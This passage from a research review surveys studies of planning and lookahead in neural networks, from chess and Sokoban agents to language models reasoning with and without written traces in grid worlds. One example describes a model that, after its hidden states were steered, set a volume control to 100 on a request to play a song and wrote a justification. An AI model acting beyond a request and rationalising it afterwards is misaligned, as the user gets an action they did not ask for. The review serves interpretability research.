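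The results also depend heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land:

| Where the first three plies land | Effect of overwriting the landing square of ply 3 | Role of head L12H12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reply captures the piece that just moved, and ply 3 lands elsewhere | Strongest | Large |
| All three plies land on different squares | Intermediate | Smaller |
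| Ply 3 captures the piece that made the reply | Weakest | No direct transfer from ply 3 to ply 1 |

L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. Leela seems to have several specialised mechanisms, so it is risky to quote one lookahead depth for the whole network. A probe identifies the destination squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but overwriting the network's activations on those squares has no clear direct effect on Leela's choice.

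### When Leela finds the move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied Leela's output stage to the hidden states after each layer to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles that passed filters otherwise similar to Jenner and colleagues', an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one.

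Leela was still looking ahead in the puzzles it failed. As before, the landing square of ply 3 was unusually important and L12H12 carried information from it. A probe found ply 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of the failures this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose.

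Sandmann and colleagues trace the failures to late layers that favor safe moves. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When they altered the hidden states at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. The tree search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move, on average, so the training objective did not cause the failures. A more likely cause is a learned heuristic that works in ordinary positions but fails in rare ones.

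A short-sighted move is therefore weak evidence that a network looks only a few moves ahead. The network may have represented the better move's consequences, and they may even have raised that move's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it.

### From a map of a maze to a plan

A network may also represent its surroundings accurately without having a plan. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers on mazes in text form. The model reads a shuffled list of which squares connect, then a start and a goal, and writes the path. Simple probes could reconstruct almost the entire maze from the hidden state of the token just before the path. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) altered the hidden features that represented single connections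 in its own models, which then wrote paths that fitted the altered maze. Adding a connection worked better than removing one.

These experiments establish that the models use an internal map, but having a map does not mean having worked out the route. The better of the two models that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied made the right first choice of direction in 86.7% of mazes with forks, while it took the right step from a random point on the path 98.0% of the time. The first choice is also the hard part of the star-graph task.

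Sokoban provides better evidence of whole plans. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The networks in these studies are recurrent and perform three rounds of computation for each move. They were trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in simulator or search procedure.

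In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto each square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

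To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed its hidden state so that the squares on the short route carried the signal for "never" and the start of the long route carried the signal for the matching direction. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random signals of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

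Taufeeque and colleagues made similar changes on difficult standard levels. In 82.5% of cases, they could send a box in at least one new direction that did not trap it. Once they stopped intervening, though, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes how the plan forms. The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these marks one or a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. If a wall blocks a route, negative values spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

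Researchers have not fully settled whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search from both ends. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they found no values attached to competing plans. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them, but the choice does not depend on calculating total reward.

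In training, the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, and it learned to prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network discounts long routes by giving them a weaker signal. The agent chooses a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its choices therefore result from how quickly its plans form, even though they look like a time preference based on the penalty for each step.

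### Silent computing steps before acting

Researchers can also give the Sokoban network more time to compute before it moves by showing it the same picture of the level several times and discarding the moves it outputs. The network gets no new information about the level, but it can keep updating its hidden state. This is the closest counterpart to deliberation in a network that doesn't generate text.

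Bush and colleagues gave the agent five such steps, or fifteen extra rounds of computation, and found that the plans decoded by their probes matched its later behaviour better and better. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six silent steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate fell slightly beyond sixteen steps. The levels that needed the extra time tended to have longer solutions.

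They also compared the agent's behaviour with and without six silent steps of extra time, on levels that it solved only with those steps. When it had to act at once, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution. With time to compute, it gave up the quick reward for placing that box and completed the level. In this setting, longer deliberation made the agent less myopic, probably because its plan had more time to develop before an irreversible move.

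The agent also learned to get this time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during the circle, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. Giving the agent six silent steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of silent steps, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

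The benefit of waiting depends on training. Bush and colleagues examined the network at many stages of its training and found that extra time began to help at about the stage when probes could reliably decode its plans. More computing time is of little use to a network that has not learned to use it to plan, and the same may be true of a language model given more room to write.

### How far the results carry over to language model agents

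Each of these networks was trained on one kind of problem. Leela learned from millions of positions in which a tree search had already identified the moves worth considering, and the Sokoban agents trained on hundreds of thousands of levels. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. A language model learns mostly from text on every subject, much of which doesn't require planning moves, so we can't infer how far it looks ahead from how far Leela does. The chess and Sokoban results still show that training can produce look-ahead in a network that has no search procedure and writes no text.

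The games also have fixed rules and no hidden information, so a network can store the effects of actions in its weights. Leela does this in its rook heads, and the Sokoban network does it in the weights that extend a route. An agent on an unfamiliar website has to guess what a button will do, so look-ahead that is reliable over fifty steps in Sokoban could fail after two or three steps on such a site.

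The architectures differ too. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it can keep developing an unfinished plan from one round to the next, whereas a standard language model has to write down a late-layer result before its early layers can use it. The benefit of silent steps therefore supports giving a language model more serial computation, but it does not show that the model's text will contain a plan or that the plan will be good.

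Silent look-ahead also complicates experiments on written reasoning. If a language model can already look a few steps ahead in one forward pass, turning its reasoning off will not reduce its look-ahead depth to one, and the comparison will measure only what the writing adds. If an edit to the reasoning trace leaves the action unchanged, the agent may not have looked ahead, or it may have done so in its hidden states. Telling these apart requires causal interventions on the model itself, like those researchers have used to study how a model prepares a rhyme before it writes the line.

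## Planning inside language models that write no reasoning

A language model that writes no reasoning can still prepare later words in its hidden states. How far ahead it does so is the baseline for judging what written reasoning adds. Early studies tried to predict a model's future output from its hidden states, and later studies changed those states to test whether the model was planning.

### Predicting later words from hidden states

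A model's hidden states at one token may contain information about more than the next token. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. They used a single hidden state to predict the tokens two or more positions after it. At some layers, their predictions agreed with the model's own more than 48% of the time.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict features of a model's complete answer, such as its length, from the hidden states that produce the answer's first token. They conclude that the model is planning its response if the probes do better than a trivial guess.

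How far ahead such predictions work depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measured how much information a model's early computation shares with tokens at increasing distances. For text generated from a formal grammar, the shared information declined steadily with distance, so the computation mostly concerned the next few tokens. In a long path-finding task, the shared information stayed comparatively high for later tokens.

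Predicting a model's later output with a probe does not prove that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet continuing the series takes no planning. Predicting the length of an answer has a similar problem. A request for a detailed recipe makes a long answer likely, so a probe can predict the length from the request even if the model has not planned its answer.

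### Computing early for later words

Wu and colleagues compared two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model prepares for a later token by computing something that doesn't help predict the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, but the result is also useful for predicting later ones. For example, a model may work out that a text is about cooking in order to predict the next word, and that information also helps it predict the word after that.

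To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used their myopic training scheme, which does not use errors at later tokens to adjust the computation at earlier ones. A network trained this way can still read the hidden states of earlier tokens, but it is never trained to make those states useful for later predictions. The myopia gap is the difference in prediction error between the best such network and the best ordinary one. A large gap means that the task benefits from pre-caching.

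They first built a task in which pre-caching should matter. At each position n the network reads a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n.

The network only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it must add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer network can do this by computing one sine at every position and adding up ten of them later, but it has great difficulty computing all ten at once.

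With p = 0.01, the ordinary network had an error of 0.096 and the myopically trained one 1.10. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26. The ordinary network computed sines in advance even though, at this p, about 90% of them never become useful. Linear probes could recover each sine from the first layer's output at its own position. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because the sine has almost no linear relationship with the input number.

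The result was different on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, from scratch with both ordinary and myopic training. Its error in predicting the next token, measured by cross-entropy, was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version given only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text, although its training did not reward computing information at one token to help predict later ones.

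They also tested whether the ordinary model sacrifices accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. A second network received the ordinary model's hidden states for all earlier tokens and was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was sacrificing very little accuracy. For small models on ordinary text, most of what probes find is explained by breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the present prediction that also help with later ones.

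Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the largest ones. But these runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to unlearn pre-caching in a short run. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the models could not prepare for tokens further ahead than that.

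Pre-caching also falls short of planning. The network that stores a sine doesn't represent a later output as a goal, and the stored sine doesn't change what the network writes in the meantime.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case that meets the stricter standard. They broke down the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, into features that each tend to be active for one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line.

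When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the earlier words to lead up to it. The model was therefore using its representation of the rhyme to write the rest of the line.

The plan covered one short line of verse. Rhyme is also a favourable case for finding planning, because a poet who doesn't think of the last word in advance will often get stuck. Since Claude's weights are not public, outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on the same model.

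### How planning changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in open models. They define latent planning as requiring both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a word causes it to output that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

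A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model can predict "is" without representing Austin.

For their main tests they needed sentences in which the next word does depend on the one after it:

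| Task | Start of the text | Later word | Next word, which has to agree with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | accountant | an |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | 1 | is |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | pulpo (octopus) | el |

The tests covered five Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but a model can do this without planning because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better where "an" was correct, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those sentences right.

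In the dog example, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but they did not use that number to choose the verb one token earlier, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

To see how the larger models succeed, Hanna and Ameisen traced how features inside them influenced one another. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of part of each layer using a small number of active features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article, and it activated other features that raise the probability of "an".

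Two interventions tested whether the planning features affect the choice between "a" and "an". In sentences that a model got right, the researchers set these features to zero, and accuracy on "an" fell. In sentences it got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and accuracy on "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on "a", and boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Boosting the planning features also raised accuracy on "an" in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When these models fail on "an", far fewer planning features are active than when they succeed.

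Hanna and Ameisen had to rule out a simpler explanation, that the feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the two often occur together. When they boosted the planning features again while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through the features in between. Another possible objection is that "an accountant" is in effect one long word to the model, which would leave nothing to plan. They reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the models also plan. The experiments were less successful on the Spanish task.

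This is convincing evidence of planning, but only two tokens ahead. In both successful tasks, the planned word comes right after the word that has to agree with it.

### Rhyming without planning the line

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the other models could not have memorised them, and then had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

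The features show how larger models rhyme even though they begin the second line with little planning for its ending. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound there activate similar features in the second line, which make a rhyming word more likely.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Since they rhyme only about 60% of the time without interference, this is good evidence of forward planning.

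The intervention also changed the middle of the second line. To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and changed lines and had the model supply it, while still steering it toward the new sound. If the changed line had been written to fit the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after it than after the original line. It was equally likely to do so after either one.

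In a small minority of couplets, the larger models activated a feature for the rhyming word shortly before writing it, which hints at planning. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the feature's word, such as "in the night". Larger models did this more often, but few outputs made sense, contained the word and adapted the context to it. The results were also sensitive to how strongly the features were activated.

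A Claude model chose the words of a line to fit its last word, while Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters mostly did not. Size or training may explain the difference, and studying one model family cannot separate the two. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, which is the same leak as in the star-graph task. They suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure.

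They also think that models learn to plan in one kind of task at a time, starting with simple tasks that are common in training. If so, how far ahead a model plans when writing verse is a poor guide to how far ahead it plans when choosing which file to edit.

### How many steps frontier models take silently

An agent that chooses an action without writing out its reasoning has to work out in its hidden states what the action leads to, and then what that leads to. Researchers have measured how many dependent steps a model can manage this way, mostly with chained questions. One example is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The model has to recall that he died at 86 before it can identify the element as radon.

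A correct answer may come from memory if the two facts appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) prevented this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Newer models do better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions for which guessing the most common answer scores below 5%. The older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. The table shows how two later models scored, first answering directly and then with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler.

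| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of its answer and counted any response that still contained reasoning as wrong.

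Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts. When Greenblatt put the facts needed for each step into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step ones. An agent whose options are described on the screen may therefore be able to reason through more steps without writing them down than one that has to remember what each option does.

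GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, goes well beyond these results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) found that the model made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups without writing reasoning. These chains are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's questions about stored facts, but ten dependent steps is a lot for a model that answers immediately.

Researchers also express this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the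 problems were in its training data.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 31 sets of short-answer problems to estimate that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail much longer problems. Astra solved nearly everything in many of the sets, and a curve fitted to the real results alone gave two and a half hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of much longer problems and counted them all as failures, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

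The half-hour horizon measures how hard a problem is for people, not how far ahead Astra plans, and much of that time may go into arithmetic or recalling a theorem. On puzzles that require looking ahead, the same tests give far shorter horizons. Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles, with an estimated horizon of about one minute. It solved 70% of the puzzles in Tower of London, a psychological test in which the player rearranges balls on pegs in as few moves as possible, with an estimated horizon of about 17 seconds.

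Each of the ten lookups has one correct result, which determines the next lookup, so Astra follows a single path. Looking ahead ten moves would require following several paths and comparing where they end. Still, the chains suggest that Astra can follow one promising line of action for several steps without writing any reasoning.

Filler tokens, which contain no reasoning, can sometimes improve a model's answers, and this complicates experiments that switch written reasoning off. When the numbers from 1 to 500 followed each problem, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%, though on several other tests filler made little difference, and on one it lowered the score. Filler cannot carry an intermediate result back to the lower layers, because its content is fixed in advance. But it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel and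 store results for the final answer, and Wu and colleagues found signs in a multiplication task that pre-caching makes this possible. If an agent chooses better after writing a page of reasoning, part of the gain could come from the extra tokens, whatever they contain. Replacing the page with filler of the same length would measure that part.

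## Plans decoded from the model before, during and after it reasons in writing

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can examine its hidden states at the end of the prompt, throughout the reasoning and just before the action. If deliberation lengthens the planning horizon, the later hidden states should contain more information about distant moves. In the most direct test so far, they contained more information about the next few moves and less about the moves after those. One of several possible explanations is that reasoning makes the agent short-sighted.

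### Maps, distances and routes

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, from open floors to mazes. At each step the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier reasoning, so it planned every move afresh. They set its reasoning effort to "low" because the model otherwise failed to finish on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. They collected hidden states from the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three before the action, and trained probes on each set.

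One probe reconstructed the map by taking the hidden states and a square's coordinates and classifying the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its accuracy fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Even the map from before reasoning missed many walls, though it placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average.

Another probe estimated the number of steps to the goal. Reasoning reduced its average error slightly, from 3.16 steps to 2.67. The distance depends on the whole remaining route, so the hidden states before the action still contain some information about the distant future.

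The most important probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It output all ten at once, because a probe that predicts one move at a time can use its earlier predictions to make later ones. Arghal and colleagues trained the ten-move probe on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300. A prediction of several moves counted as correct only if every move matched.

| Moves that must all match | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
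| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | Lower | Higher | 6.3% to 0.4% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the general layout toward choosing the next move. The gain for the first move is large, but the reversal at five moves is much less certain. If the 7.3% is out of all 300 test runs, it represents only 22 of them. The routes averaged 4.93 moves, so many had ended by the point where the reversal appears.

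The probe also may not have found a plan. It was trained to predict the moves the agent actually made, and the agent reasoned again before each one. If the goal is far to the right, a blurred map is enough for the probe to sensibly guess "right" five times in a row. Arghal and colleagues checked whether the probe was working out routes by itself. If it was, a larger probe should have done better, but a four-layer version did not consistently beat a two-layer one. This makes elaborate route-finding by the probe unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a simple rule such as moving toward the goal.

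### Vaguer beliefs, but more consistent actions

A second study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 3,194 decisions by the same model. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a fixed 9×9 grid. Four of the study's seven authors also worked on the first study, so it is not an independent replication.

Again, information about the agent's situation was harder to decode after reasoning. The probe's top guess for the agent's location was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The guess was within one step of the true location 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% afterwards. The probe's accuracy on whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

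Okcu and colleagues then asked whether the agent's action was a good choice given what the probes decoded. Their measure, the belief-action gap, has two ingredients. The first is a belief, which is the probability that the probes assign to each possible state s. The second is a value g for each state, which the researchers inferred from the agent's own choices by finding the values that made those choices most likely. For an action a, the gap is

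R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where T(s, a) is again the resulting state and E is the average over the states in the belief. In an example that the researchers constructed, moving right has an average value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. An agent that moves right therefore has a gap of 1.48. If the agent could learn its true state before choosing, it could average 5.34. The further difference of 1.39 is due to uncertainty, so it doesn't count toward the gap.

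| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The researchers produced the "before" column by making the model choose a move without reasoning. After reasoning, its actions fitted the decoded beliefs better, although the beliefs were vaguer. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 when the researchers used only states that were not in the probes' training data.

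Part of this improvement may come from the method. Okcu and colleagues inferred one set of values for the agent before reasoning and another for after. The first set correctly predicted 29.2% of new actions and the second 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four moves. Values that predict choices poorly tend to leave a large gap, whatever the agent's reasons were.

The gap also doesn't measure lookahead depth, since an agent could have a gap of zero either by comparing complete routes or by always preferring the square nearest the goal.

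### When the next move settles

Okcu and colleagues cut 1,276 traces at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a move immediately, to see when it settles on one. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model committed to its move at a median of 49% of the way through the trace, after changing its preference six times on average. This median was 32% for the shortest quarter of traces and 60% for the longest.

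The model usually settled on a move well before its written reasoning reached a conclusion. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a clear conclusion in the text, the forced choice almost always stabilised before that conclusion appeared, by a median of 523 tokens.

Models also settle on an answer before the end of the trace on problems with a single answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics, logic and science problems, keeping only traces where the model needed its reasoning to give the right answer. They cut each trace after every sentence and located the sentence that produced the largest rise in the model's confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, this sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the problem set. For a Gemma 4 model from Google, it came at 13% to 23%. On competition mathematics,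 GPT-OSS-20B's confidence rose abruptly, with the largest increase typically 4.6 times the second largest, whereas the same model's preferences in the grid world settled gradually.

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after this sentence matters, by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore has some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because they deleted the rest of the trace when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model had no later text in which to correct them.

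Models seem to commit to an answer earlier on easier tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on general-knowledge questions and on harder, graduate-level science questions. On the easier questions, a probe could often predict the final answer from the start of the trace. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On the harder questions, the probe's accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1.

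Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then pushed the models' hidden states toward or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test and direction. In one example, a model was asked to play a song but had only a volume control. It originally declined, but after the push it set the volume to 100 and wrote a justification for doing so.

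Training can produce the opposite pattern. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons about whether to intervene or abstain. Before the reasoning, a probe for the decision scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a text-only baseline, and the score rose sharply only at the end of the trace. When the model answered without reasoning, the score was 0.997. Information about the type of intervention needed was strongest before the reasoning and then faded, much like the map in the grid world. *Why2Speak* takes this to mean that the model first identifies the problem and then decides whether to intervene. Models can also be trained specifically to delay commitment. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that early confidence is associated with more errors in the reasoning, and that penalising it during training reduced those errors without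 lowering accuracy.

A model that commits early may still have looked far ahead, because it may have compared distant consequences before committing. The grid-world traces offer little support for this, though. Okcu and colleagues had a model classify the sentences in 1,004 of them. Before commitment, 68% of sentences described the grid and 25% worked on a solution. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on a solution. Much of the problem-solving text therefore comes after the model has settled on its next move, which is roughly what the greedy account predicts. But six changes of preference are hard to reconcile with a model that simply justifies its first choice.

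### How far ahead the trace itself is predictable

The grid-world studies predicted moves from hidden states before and after the reasoning trace. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used hidden states from within the trace. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes a single token's hidden state and predicts either the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer. They applied it to 12 tasks, including commonsense questions, mathematics and puzzles that need many explicit steps. They studied two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning to make its reasoning as regular as possible.

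In the parity task, the model goes through a sequence of digits one by one to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Tele-Lens gave the correct answer an average probability of between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance, after each of the digits shortly before the last. After the last digit, the average rose to 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In another puzzle, about whether two points in a graph are connected, the answer likewise became decodable only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

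Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon", but the parity result supports a narrower claim. The running count doesn't determine the answer until the last digit, so Tele-Lens could have succeeded earlier only if the model had already counted the remaining digits internally. The theory suggests that a single forward pass cannot do this for long sequences. A model can plan to count every digit, and carry out that plan perfectly, without knowing the result in advance.

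Their results for later tokens are more general. With the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. It stayed high for longer only on tasks such as parity, where the trace follows a fixed pattern. Qwen3-32B's tokens were harder to predict throughout. But eight tokens is often less than a sentence, and a model may encode which corridor it will take without encoding the words that will describe it.

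The probe could not reliably predict the length of the reasoning either, except on parity, where longer sequences take longer to count. On commonsense questions, the first few hidden states contained some information about the final answer. Answers read from these states were less accurate than those the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues call this information a "gist" and not a plan.

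### Three explanations for the missing moves

One explanation for the grid-world results is that the plan itself narrows as the model reasons, because the model stops using information about distant moves and concentrates on the one it has to output. Some of what Arghal and colleagues saw in the reasoning traces fits this explanation. When parts of the grid were hidden, the model's reasoning focused almost entirely on the next step and rarely mentioned its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had the same "tunnel vision" and moved toward dead ends it had already seen.

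However, only the information gathered at the last few tokens has narrowed. In a standard transformer, the hidden states of the prompt do not change once the model has computed them, and the model can use them when processing any later token. Whatever the probe decoded before the reasoning is therefore still available when the model chooses its move.

The agent in this experiment also has little reason to keep a longer plan there, because it has to output only one move and will reason again before the next. It needs only "up" at that moment, even if it chose "up" by following a twelve-move route.

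Another explanation is that the plan is now in the written text, which the probe doesn't measure. A model that has written down a route doesn't need to keep the whole route in the hidden state of its last token, because it can attend to the earlier text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes attention heads that retrieve an earlier written result for use in the next step.

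Okcu and colleagues found strong evidence that the written reasoning trace controls the next move. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of a trace from another, in which the agent had moved in a different direction. The model then gave the transplanted trace's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the trace. The prompt still contained the correct grid, so the model was relying more on the trace's account of the situation than on the grid.

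Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers inserted a statement that, after rechecking the grid, the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. When the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

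Editing activations did much less. Okcu and colleagues changed the hidden states of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the model was:

| Change to the hidden states | How often the model chose the intended move |
| --- | --- |
| Push toward the intended move | 3.6% |
| Push of the same size in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Copy a small part of the state from another trace | 0% |
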